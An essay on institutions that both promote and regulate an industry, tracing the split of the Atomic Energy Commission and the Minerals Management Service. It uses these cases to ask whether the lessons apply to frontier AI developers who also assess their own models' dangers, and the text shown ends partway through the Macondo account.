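# Separating promotion from regulation: the Atomic Energy Commission, the Minerals Management Service and the question for AI developers

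## What it means for one body to promote and to regulate

Governments often want an industry to grow and also want to stop it from hurting people, and they have sometimes given both jobs to a single body. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held both for civilian nuclear power, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Department of the Interior, held both for offshore oil and gas. Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Interior Department divided MMS by its own order in 2010 and 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and recombined most of the offshore parts in July 2026. The companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers) now have a similar dual role, since they also judge how dangerous those models are. It is an open question whether the experience of the two energy agencies applies to them.

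A body's promotional role is to help an industry grow, by funding it, leasing it land or seabed, doing research for it, arguing its case or collecting revenue from it. Its regulatory role is to set and enforce limits on the industry to protect people and the environment. A body with a dual mandate has both roles. For example, a town might run a food market through an office that rents out the stalls, inspects the kitchens and can close dirty ones. The town counts on the rent. Each closure makes the food safer but leaves a stall empty, so even an honest inspector may worry about the lost rent.

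According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, Congress made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. AEC officials then had to write rules that would protect the public without stunting a new industry.

MMS's promotional work was leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting revenue from oil, gas, coal and other minerals. It collected about $13 billion a year, roughly 95% of the Interior Department's revenue, based on figures in the department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). It also regulated the drilling. Collecting revenue is a form of promotion because royalties rise with output, so managers who are responsible for royalties have a reason to dislike anything that slows production.

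People disagree about which of these tasks conflict. Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary who broke up MMS, called its missions "distinct and conflicting". The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* uses the more careful phrase "potentially conflicting". The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the 2026 order that reunited the offshore bureaus, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, but refers to a conflict between leasing and safety only as "perceived".

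Dual mandates are also more common than the two cases suggest. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) uses the term "multiple-purpose regulators" for agencies that regulate and also have another important function. His examples include the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and sets monetary policy, and Japan's nuclear safety agency at the time of the Fukushima accident, which sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Combining functions can have practical benefits. In 2010 Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker told Congress that the Federal Reserve's knowledge made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks, and defenders of the arrangement added that contact with the banks gave it data for monetary policy. Carrigan distinguishes goals from tasks, and argues that two goals can conflict while the daily work on one still helps with the other. For example, a geologist who estimates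 the value of a stretch of seabed for leasing learns things a safety inspector can use.

### Conflict of interest, capture and incapacity

A bad approval from an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry can have at least three explanations, and public debate after a disaster tends not to distinguish between them.

Much of the careful writing on conflict of interest comes from medicine, though the National Academies observe that even there people use the term inconsistently. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* usefully defines it as circumstances that create a real or perceived risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects anyone's judgment. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* distinguishes the conflicts of an individual physician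 from those of an organisation, such as a hospital or medical society, that has its own financial interests. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, applies the term to MMS, which from its creation in 1982 both collected revenue from offshore drilling and oversaw it.

The medical definition of a conflict of interest doesn't fully fit a government agency. A doctor's primary interest is clearly the patient. An agency with a dual mandate has two official duties, and its officials can neglect safety while fulfilling their legal duty to promote the industry. For such an agency, a conflict of interest is therefore a conflict between its own goals.

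In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, starts from the fact that every federal agency has several goals, set by Congress, the president or the public. He predicts that agencies "will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with measurable ones, because success on the hard-to-measure goals brings fewer rewards (quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide*, 2008). Accidents that did not happen are hard to count, unlike acres leased or dollars collected. Carrigan is less sure that safety must suffer. He argues that political and public pressure largely determines which mission an agency favours, and that this pressure can push either way.

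Capture is a different fault, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees, whatever its formal mandate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for it. Regulation must move, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry's own intent and action must cause the move. A rule that merely benefits an industry is therefore not enough. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from it, and evidence that the industry pushed for the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

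Carpenter and Moss think that commentators diagnose capture far too readily. One example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that an interested lawyer predicted it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new agency and policy, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and it gives no reason to abolish the regulator.

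Incapacity, the least dramatic of the three, means having too few staff, or staff with too little skill, to do the job. Headcount alone does not establish it. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts the MMS workforce at roughly 1,600 before the break-up, but those employees also leased the seabed and collected revenue, and whether there were enough of them depends on how difficult the work was.

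One episode shows how hard the faults are to tell apart from outside. Two weeks after BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, MMS finalised a rule on controlling undersea pressure in deepwater drilling. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure* recounts that the text came from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, whose language MMS had adopted dozens of times before. The agency received two favourable public comments, one from an industry committee and one from BP. This looks like capture and may have been. Honigsberg lists industry-drafted rules in an article that blames a conflict of interest. But an agency short of specialist engineers would also borrow technical rules from those who had the engineers to write them. To choose between these readings, we would need to know whether the borrowed text was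 weaker than what a well-staffed and disinterested agency would have written, and whether the trade group had worked to make it so.

### One permit, approved for different reasons

Suppose an operator (the company that runs the hazardous activity) applies to drill a deep well. The application relies on a shut-off valve whose tests stopped well below the pressure the drillers expect. A sound reviewer would hold the permit for the six months the operator needs to test the valve properly, but the agency approves it in three weeks.

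Perhaps the reviewer saw the gap and reported it. Her director is also responsible for the region's royalty income, and a six-month delay would push the well into next year's figures. He signs, on condition that the test data follow later. Nobody from the company has lobbied him, but he has a conflict of interest. Structural separation addresses the cause by moving the two roles into different organisations, instead of telling one organisation to balance them. A director who wasn't responsible for royalties would not have that reason to avoid a delay.

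Industry can also capture an agency whose only duty is safety. In a hypothetical case, the operators' trade group has persuaded officials over several years to adopt a testing standard with a generous pressure allowance that the group knew was unsafe, and the reviewer's last two supervisors have left for jobs with drilling companies. The reviewer approves the valve because it meets the standard. This agency has no leasing office to split off. Better remedies would be limits on job moves between agency and industry, public records of meetings, and outside engineers with the standing to challenge a standard before it takes effect.

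The reviewer may instead be conscientious, with nobody trying to influence her, but miss the gap because she has forty applications on her desk and no training in deepwater pressure. In that case the agency needs more reviewers, better pay and training. Separation could make the problem worse. If only six people in the agency understand such valves, a split may leave three on each side, or none in the office that reviews permits.

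After a blowout, the file might show the same application, missing test and signature whichever fault led to the approval. An investigator has to ask whether the agency would have held back the permit if the royalties had gone to another agency's budget, if the trade group had stayed away, or if the reviewer had known more. In a real agency, the answer may be yes to more than one of these, because one fault can contribute to another. For example, managers who care most about lease sales may keep the inspection staff small, so a conflict of interest looks like incapacity.

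### Degrees of separation

Separation can go further or less far, and each arrangement leaves something in common between the promoters and the regulators.

The mildest form of separation keeps one agency and puts the two groups of staff in different offices. They still share a head, a budget and a public reputation. Carrigan notes that the walls between them can be reporting lines, distance, different professional backgrounds or information systems that do not connect, and that some of these arise unplanned. Walls help staff to see what their own job is for. But in his statistical comparison of US agencies, multiple-purpose regulators performed worse than others even after he had allowed for confusion about goals. He attributes this to the walls also blocking the exchange of information that was a reason to combine the roles. Congress chose an arrangement of this kind for the Federal Reserve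 in 2010, when it left bank supervision there and added a vice chairman for supervision to the existing board. The Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) of 2026 also has this kind of arrangement, with one director in charge of both leasing and safety. The Department of the Interior has told that director to establish "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcement.

Separate bureaus in one department have their own directors, but those directors report to the same superiors. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011) put leasing in the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and safety in the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), both under the same assistant secretary. Revenue went to the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) under a different assistant secretary, so the order separated revenue from safety at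 a higher level than it separated leasing from safety. It also left inspection and enforcement for offshore renewable energy with BOEM until there was enough activity to justify moving them. BOEM and BSEE had separate budget accounts, which the Department of the Interior (2026) proposed to reunite. All three bodies answered to the Secretary of the Interior, and a later Secretary could reverse by order the division an earlier one had made by order. The orders of 2010–2011 and 2026 cite the same reorganisation plan of 1950 as their authority.

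Promotion and regulation are further separated when they belong to agencies that don't share a department. When Congress broke up the AEC, it gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotional work to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The same president still chose the leaders of both, Congress still approved both budgets, and both needed nuclear engineers. But no cabinet secretary oversaw both agencies, and reuniting them would have required a new law.

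A regulator can also be independent in its budget and appointments. Carrigan's example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to take over consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and several other agencies. The bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve and draws its money from the Federal Reserve's income, but under the 2010 act the president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the Federal Reserve's governors cannot review its rules, enforcement actions or budget. A body's place on the organisation chart is therefore a poor guide to its independence. Even a regulator like this shares a president and a Congress with the promoters, faces the industry's lobbyists and competes with the industry for staff.

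### Timeline

- 1 August 1946: President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, the starting point of *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*.
- 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act makes commercial nuclear power possible and gives the AEC its dual mandate.
- 11 October 1974: President Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act, whose passage Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, recount in detail.
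- 19 January 1975: The NRC and ERDA begin work.
- 1 October 1977: ERDA becomes part of the new Department of Energy.
- 19 January 1982: Interior Secretary James Watt creates MMS by order.
- April 2010: The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explodes in the Gulf of Mexico.
- 19 May 2010: Salazar orders the division of MMS.
- June 2010: MMS becomes the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, an interim body.
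- 1 October 2010: The revenue arm becomes ONRR, according to the Department of the Interior's *The BSEE and BOEM Separation* (2011).
- 1 October 2011: BOEM and BSEE replace the interim body, the last step in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS* (2011).
- 3 April 2026: The Department of the Interior (2026) announces a phased plan to bring BOEM and BSEE together.
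- 10 July 2026: Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signs the order that creates the MMA, as reported by Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. ONRR stays separate.

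## How the Atomic Energy Commission came to be split

### The tasks that Congress gave the AEC

The AEC began as a weapons agency. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* "for the development and control of atomic energy", and control then meant a government monopoly. The AEC had to own all fissionable material and the plants that made bomb components (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992). Its main work was to produce that material and develop and test weapons. The law also encouraged it to look into civilian uses, but there was no private nuclear industry for it to regulate.

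The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors if the AEC licensed them. The AEC now supplied, subsidised and promoted the industry while also inspecting it and enforcing the rules. Walker writes that the agency devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and the promotion of nuclear power, with regulation a distant third.

Most of the AEC's experts worked for contractors. In 1969 the agency employed about 7,200 people, while its contractors employed about 125,000, including the scientists at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois. Regulators at headquarters depended on these laboratories for experiments on how a reactor would behave in an accident.

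In Congress, one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw both the agency's promotion of atomic energy and its regulation. The committee had nine members from each chamber and considered every bill on atomic energy, and the House and Senate usually accepted its advice. If its members cared more about growth than about safety, no other committee was well placed to object.

### The Fermi permit

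*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) describes how an application in January 1956 tested the AEC's wish not to hold back the industry. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, wanted to build a reactor named after the physicist Enrico Fermi on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor would be a fast breeder, a type that makes more fissionable fuel than it consumes. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months before the application.

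A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed such proposals for the AEC. In June 1956 the panel concluded that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC declined to publish this advice and granted the construction permit in August.

The commissioners defended the permit on the grounds that licensing had two stages. A company needed a permit to build a reactor, and later a separate licence, with a full finding on safety, to run it. Research could therefore continue during construction, and the AEC could still refuse the operating licence if the doubts remained. Several labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit in court, arguing that the AEC would find it very hard to refuse the licence once the company had spent a fortune on the plant. An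 appeals court agreed with them in 1960, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961.

An agency with no promotional role could have used the same two-stage argument, but the AEC was also supporting the Fermi project as part of a programme to get private companies to demonstrate new kinds of reactor. It was therefore judging the safety of a plant whose success it had planned for. It also withheld from the public the one document that would have let others check its judgment. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, although nobody outside the plant was hurt.

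### Separate staff under the same commissioners

Until 1961, the AEC's regulators worked under the general manager, whose main job was to run the reactor development programmes. That year the AEC put them under a director of regulation, who reported directly to the five commissioners. In 1963 it moved the regulatory and development staffs to different locations.

The commissioners themselves still had both jobs. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that would split the agency, describes their development work as many times larger than their regulatory work in money, people and facilities, so they left the daily supervision of safety to the director. Of 7,439 AEC employees in 1974, about 1,400 were in the regulatory division.

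The committee called that division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. In fiscal year 1969, regulation had $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC budgeted for civilian reactor development and regulation together, or about 4%. By 1974 it had $54 million of $386 million, or 14%. The figures also suggest that the regulators were catching up from a very low start. The number of nuclear plants running, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247 over the same years, so the regulatory budget per plant more than doubled, although reactors were getting larger and prices were rising.

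The 1961 reform also left safety research on the development side. Milton Shaw, who headed the Division of Reactor Development and Technology for eight years, controlled the AEC's design of new reactors and all of its reactor safety research. People in the national laboratories said his great ambition was to be known as the father of the breeder reactor. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), the source for these details, dates from the time of the dispute and takes the critics' side, but much of its evidence is sworn testimony and internal letters.

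Under this arrangement, the AEC could easily divert money meant for safety. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, found that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. Safety work for future breeder reactors took a large share of the rest, leaving less for research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were then building. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had urged more research on those water-cooled reactors since 1966.

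### Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

The first major setback to the AEC's way of regulating was a court ruling that concerned the environment more than accidents. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. A nuclear plant of that period needed about 50% more cooling water than a coal or oil plant of the same capacity, and discharged it warm into a river, lake or bay. The AEC had long held that its authority covered only radiation. Its new rules let licensing boards ignore other environmental effects unless someone raised them, and accept another agency's assurance that a plant met water standards.

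Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC. In the summer of 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had to weigh environmental costs itself in every licensing decision, whether or not anyone had objected. Licensing slowed while the AEC rewrote its procedures.

James Schlesinger, an economist, became chairman of the AEC in August 1971 and chose not to appeal against the ruling. In October he told a meeting of the nuclear industry that the AEC should act as a referee in the public interest, and that solving the industry's commercial problems was not its job. This was a large change of policy for an agency that had spent 17 years helping companies into the business. Because Schlesinger made it without any change in the law, his successors were not legally bound to keep it.

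### The hearings on emergency cooling

Emergency core cooling soon put Schlesinger's policy to a harder test. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fission products continue to decay. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so. If that system fails, the metal cladding around the fuel overheats and ruptures, and within about an hour the molten core could melt through the bottom of its steel vessel.

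Nobody had tried such a system on a full-size reactor, so engineers relied on computer simulations, which the industry called codes. In November and December 1970, the AEC tested the idea on a small model at its Idaho test station. The codes had predicted that the emergency water would cool the model core, but steam escaping through the break swept the water out with it. The model was too crude to show that a real reactor would behave this way, but the tests cast doubt on the codes, and the case for licensing real reactors depended on them.

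An AEC task force drafted interim criteria for emergency cooling in a few weeks, and the commissioners adopted them on 29 June 1971. Every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet them. Stricter criteria might have forced utilities to run reactors at lower power or rebuild parts of them, and each month of delay to a new plant cost its owner millions of dollars.

Some of the AEC's own regulators had objected. Morris Rosen, a branch chief in the Division of Reactor Standards, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, wrote to the task force on 1 June that the codes could not predict a cooling system's performance well enough to serve as a basis for licensing. Experiments at Oak Ridge had also shown fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the criteria would allow. Swollen rods can block the channels that the cooling water must flow through. The AEC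 cancelled funding for these experiments the same month it issued the criteria.

A small group of outsiders made the objections public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed at MIT in 1969, was opposing the licence for a plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Its main figures in the dispute were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. They had little background in reactor engineering, but when they visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they found that the AEC's own safety experts largely agreed with them. In December a licensing board in New York told the AEC that it, too, had serious questions about the interim criteria. To avoid repeating the dispute for every plant, the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972.

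The hearing began badly for the AEC. Under threat of a lawsuit, the agency released many of its staff memos, which lawyers for the environmental groups used to question its witnesses. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". G. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that if one variable in the codes were 20% lower, cooling systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of the measurements. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, thought the criteria were cautious enough but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did. Philip Rittenhouse, who had run the Oak Ridge fuel experiments, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.

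The hearing also exposed how Shaw's division handled bad news. J. Curtis Haire, who managed the safety programme at the contractor that ran the Idaho tests, testified that his laboratory had to send its reports to Shaw's office before publication, and had cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. He believed the division wanted to avoid questions from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", but said he was keeping speculation out of factual reports.

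Dissenters suffered professionally for speaking out. Rosen was moved from his post to an advisory one in early January 1972, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire also lost his job, although officials denied that this was a reprisal. Schlesinger telephoned Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, to ask that the laboratory's witnesses speak without reservation. But when Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee proposed in May 1972 to take safety research away from Shaw, Schlesinger defended Shaw. In the autumn, before the hearing had finished, the AEC told its local licensing boards to set the cooling issue aside and proceed with 17 new plants.

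In their closing statements, General Electric was willing to accept the existing criteria, but every other reactor manufacturer asked for weaker ones. Kendall and Ford argued that nobody yet knew enough to license water-cooled reactors at all. The AEC's regulatory staff proposed somewhat stricter criteria and thought that some reactors might have to run at up to 20% below full power until their owners improved them. Kendall dismissed the staff's changes as largely "cosmetic". The commissioners essentially adopted the staff's proposal on 28 December 1973. Among other changes, the rule lowered the highest permitted cladding temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

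Ford told the hearing that the regulators could not do their job because Congress had built "divided loyalties" into the AEC. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* takes the same view and argues that an independent agency would probably have dealt with emergency cooling earlier and better. The record strongly supports this view when it comes to research. Regulators needed experiments on water-cooled reactors, but the man who decided whether to fund them was more interested in breeder reactors.

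The evidence on the interim criteria is less clear. Rosen, Colmar and the task force that overruled them all worked on the regulatory side, which had been separated from Shaw's division in 1961. The commissioners, who oversaw both sides, may still have influenced the task force through their wish to keep licences moving. But a fully independent regulator in 1971 would also have faced dozens of half-built plants, angry utilities and no good data. The final rule fits poorly with capture, at least in Carpenter and Moss's demanding sense, because the commissioners made the criteria stricter after most of the manufacturers had asked for weaker ones.

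The AEC made one more attempt to reform itself. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, succeeded Schlesinger as chairman in early 1973, and in May she took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's division. Shaw resigned a few weeks later. The transfer dealt with the clearest abuse, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and safety.

### Why Congress acted in 1974

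The papers of 1971–1974 show that conflict of interest was one of several motives for breaking up the AEC, and that it entered the official plans rather late. Later accounts focus on it. The NRC's summary of its first 50 years traces the agency's founding to criticism of the AEC's dual mandate, and an NRC blog post (2014) credits the United States with leading the way to "credible oversight" by separating regulator from promoter.

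President Nixon's first plan, in March 1971, was for a large Department of Natural Resources that would have set policy and funding for the AEC's research. The AEC would have kept its identity and its operating functions, and regulation would have stayed inside it. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, the administration did not propose a separate nuclear regulator until June 1973. By then Nixon wanted a single agency for all energy research, and he proposed to build it out of the AEC, which already had the laboratories and the scientists. The AEC's licensing staff had no obvious place in an agency meant to develop coal, solar and nuclear power.

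The energy crisis then sped up the process. Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973. On 7 November Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider the research agency at once, separately from his more controversial plan for a new department. He wanted the country to become self-sufficient in energy and nuclear plants to come into service in six years instead of ten, so faster licensing was also a goal. The Senate committee hoped to speed up licensing by letting the regulator license demonstration reactors built by the research agency, so that the regulator's staff would know a new technology before companies applied to use it.

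A memorandum to President Ford from his budget office, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), lists consolidating energy research as the bill's first major purpose. Separating nuclear promotion from safety regulation comes second, described as "a reform long sought by many groups", and creating a council to coordinate energy policy comes third. When the Federal Energy Administration recommended that Ford sign, the only reason it gave was its support for centralised management of energy research. The order of the list is weak evidence of what motivated individual members of Congress, but officials would probably have put separation first in a private memo if they had thought of the bill mainly as a safety reform.

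Conflict of interest mattered more to the environmental groups, and to the senators who rewrote the half of the bill that dealt with regulation. Their committee acknowledged "growing criticism" of the AEC's double role. It also worried that the regulator was too small for its work. The AEC expected the country to go from 43 reactors to about 1,000 by 2000. Another concern was that reactors would soon produce enough plutonium that terrorists might steal some for a bomb. A recent AEC study had found the protection of such materials in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulatory division gave reactor safety a higher priority. Removing promotion from the agency would not resolve this conflict between two safety goals within the regulatory division.

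By this stage almost nobody defended the old arrangement. The AEC itself had asked for the separation in 1973, and Ray testified for the administration's bill. According to the NRC's *History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to assign the two duties to different agencies. Environmental groups wanted a tougher regulator and feared that the new research agency would favour nuclear power over other energy sources. Supporters of nuclear power could hope that the public would trust a licence more if it came from an agency that did not also promote nuclear power.

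Even the bill's sponsor in the House, Chet Holifield of California, was a traditional ally of the AEC. He was a leading member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and chaired its subcommittee on licensing and regulation. The House passed his bill by 355 votes to 25 on 19 December 1973. The Senate committee approved its own version by 10 to 0 in May 1974, and the full Senate passed it in August. After negotiators reconciled the two versions, the House accepted the result by 372 to 1 on 9 October and the Senate agreed the next day. None of the agencies that the budget office consulted objected, and Ford signed the bill on 11 October.

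Eric Boyle, chief historian at the Department of Energy, co-wrote the fullest history of the Act. In the department's announcement of the book (2025), he likewise attributes the AEC's abolition to "various factors".

### What each agency received

The Act abolished the AEC and divided its work as follows. The budget and staff figures are fiscal 1975 estimates that Ford's budget office gave him when he signed the Act.

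| | NRC | ERDA |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five commissioners | One administrator |
| Main tasks | Licensing and regulating civilian reactors and nuclear materials; research to support regulation | Research on all energy sources; nuclear weapons; uranium enrichment |
| Budget | About $140 million | $4,193 million |
| Employees | About 1,900 | 7,124 |

As the Senate committee described it, the administration's original bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and kept its regulatory division as it was. The sitting commissioners would have stayed on without a new Senate vote. The committee thought this would perpetuate the old system, so it wanted the Senate to confirm every commissioner. It also abolished the post of director of regulation. The AEC had needed a director because its commissioners were busy with other work, but commissioners responsible only for safety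 could supervise regulation themselves.

The committee's most important change was to give the new regulator its own research office. The original bill would have left the regulator to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for its safety studies, much as the AEC's regulators had relied on Shaw. The senators considered the separation incomplete without an independent source of evidence. The final law kept the office as one of the NRC's three main divisions, alongside those for reactors and nuclear materials. The committee expected the regulator's operating costs to rise from about $54 million in the AEC's last full year to $125 million, with about $53 million for safety research accounting for most of the increase.

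ERDA took over most of the AEC's remaining work. Congress added coal research and other programmes from the Interior Department and some solar and geothermal work from the National Science Foundation, but about 90% of ERDA's money came with the AEC programmes. The senators worried that nuclear specialists would dominate the new agency. Their version of the bill therefore barred "unwarranted priority" for any one energy technology and reserved a minimum share of the research money for each of the others, unless Congress enacted a separate policy for non-nuclear research.

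ERDA also received the national laboratories and the roughly 85,000 contract employees who worked at the AEC's sites. The AEC's office for reactor safety research had only 54 people, all managers who commissioned experiments rather than running them. Most would move to the NRC, and the Senate committee's bill guaranteed them access to ERDA's facilities. An NRC official who doubted a cooling system could therefore order a test without asking ERDA's reactor developers for money, though the test would still usually take place in an ERDA laboratory.

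## How the Minerals Management Service came to be split

### An agency built to collect royalties

Like the AEC, MMS began with a purpose that had little to do with safety. In 1981 congressional committees heard evidence that the government was losing money on its oil and gas. Companies were under-reporting production on federal and tribal land and underpaying royalties, and thieves were stealing oil from the fields. That July, Interior Secretary James Watt appointed a commission to investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission recommended moving the department's leasing-related work into one new agency. Watt created MMS on 19 January 1982, two days before the commission's report became public.

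In May 1982 Watt amended his order to give MMS the whole programme for the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed that begins a few miles from the coast. MMS took over offshore leasing from the Bureau of Land Management and the division that supervised drilling from the Geological Survey. Eilperin and Higham (2010), in *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, write that Watt went further than the royalty panel had advised. He wanted the country to drill more and depend less on foreign oil, and he planned to offer about a billion acres of the shelf for lease within five years.

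In 1982, reformers had a reasonable case for combining the work. The House Appropriations Committee blamed the old division of duties between the two bureaus for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars", and expected a single agency to be easier to oversee.

By March 2010 MMS had about 1,700 employees and an annual budget of $348 million. It collected about $37 in revenue for every dollar in that budget. The outer continental shelf supplied about a quarter of the oil produced in the United States.

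MMS had two operating divisions under one director, whom the Interior Secretary appointed without a Senate vote. One division collected royalties, which about 2,100 companies paid each month. The other leased the seabed, reviewed the environmental effects of drilling and enforced the safety rules. The revenue staff therefore already worked apart from the people who approved wells. Leasing and safety staff shared a division, so a drilling engineer was more likely to feel pressure from colleagues who wanted the seabed developed than from the royalty accountants.

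### The royalty scandal and the safety problem

MMS had two scandals that many accounts merge, though they involved mostly different people. The first concerned the royalty-in-kind programme, under which the government took a share of companies' oil and gas instead of the usual cash royalties and sold it. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on the office in Lakewood, Colorado, that handled the sales. He found that nearly a third of the programme's staff had socialised with and accepted gifts from companies they did business with. There were also allegations of drug use and sexual relationships with people in the industry. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar told a House committee in September 2009 that he was ending the programme.

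The Lakewood staff didn't review wells. Their misconduct created a risk that the public would get too little money for its oil, and moving the safety inspectors into another agency would not have reduced that risk. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes such misconduct from what it calls a "conflict of mission" in the agency as a whole.

The second scandal, weak oversight of drilling, drew far less attention until the spill. It also involved some personal misconduct. In March 2010 the inspector general reported that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from offshore companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who ran MMS early in the Obama administration, later suggested that the trouble arose partly because many regulators lived in the same communities as the people they regulated. She proposed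 rotating the inspectors, according to the Ecological Society of America.

After the spill, the Interior Department required inspectors to recuse themselves from inspecting their former employers. Inspectors in the Gulf did so more than 50 times between September 2010 and April 2011, according to *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* (2011), the congressional testimony of the agency's new director, Michael Bromwich. He added that the policy was hard to apply in small towns where offshore companies were the main employers. Reorganising the agency would not have removed this difficulty, because the inspectors would still have lived in those towns.

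### How MMS handled the Macondo well

In March 2008 BP paid MMS about $34 million for a lease to drill in a block of the Gulf about 49 miles off Louisiana, under some 5,000 feet of water. The National Environmental Policy Act, which the AEC had failed to follow at Calvert Cliffs, also required MMS to study the environmental effects of its leasing. The agency's 2000 deepwater assessment included a substantial discussion of how hard a blowout would be to control. But MMS did not use that discussion in its later reviews of the leasing programme and the lease sale, according to Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010).

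Revenue probably had its strongest influence at this stage, since a lease sale brings in money at once and a frank account of blowouts could have led to demands for a smaller sale. But the omission could also have resulted from poor coordination between the people who wrote the studies, so it does not show that anyone left the warning out to protect a sale.

BP next needed approval for its exploration plan, which described where and how it meant to drill. MMS approved the plan in April 2009 under a "categorical exclusion", an exemption for types of action that an agency has decided normally do no significant environmental harm, so nobody analysed the effects of this particular well before approving it. The White House Council on Environmental Quality later used Macondo as the case study for its review of the agency, *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental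 Policy Act Policies* (2010).

BP's exclusion was typical. The Denver Post (2010) reported from the agency's database that 67% of the more than 6,200 exploration and development plans submitted since 2004 had received such exclusions. MMS argued that hundreds of earlier assessments had shown no need for full studies of individual projects. It had also divided the deep Gulf into 18 areas with similar marine life. Grouping sites this way is sensible for assessing routine pollution, but it gives little idea of whether a particular well might blow out.

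President Obama attributed the exemptions to a law that gave MMS only 30 days to review an exploration plan, which he said left no time for environmental review. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the AEC over emergency cooling, disagreed. In *The Minerals Management Service*, it cited a 2008 lawsuit which established that the 30 days began only once MMS had declared a plan complete, so the agency had some control over the deadline.

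Political pressure most easily explains the exemption. Congress had set a short deadline, the industry had lobbied for quick reviews, and MMS would have annoyed both by delaying the start of the 30 days. But even a longer review might not have covered a blowout, since MMS declined to analyse the worst case when it assessed a Shell drilling plan in the Arctic.

BP also had to have a spill response plan. The Denver Post reported that the plan MMS accepted for the Gulf mentioned walruses, which do not live there, and contained no way to stop a deepwater blowout. Noticing the mistake about walruses took no engineering skill, so it seems that nobody at MMS read the plan carefully.

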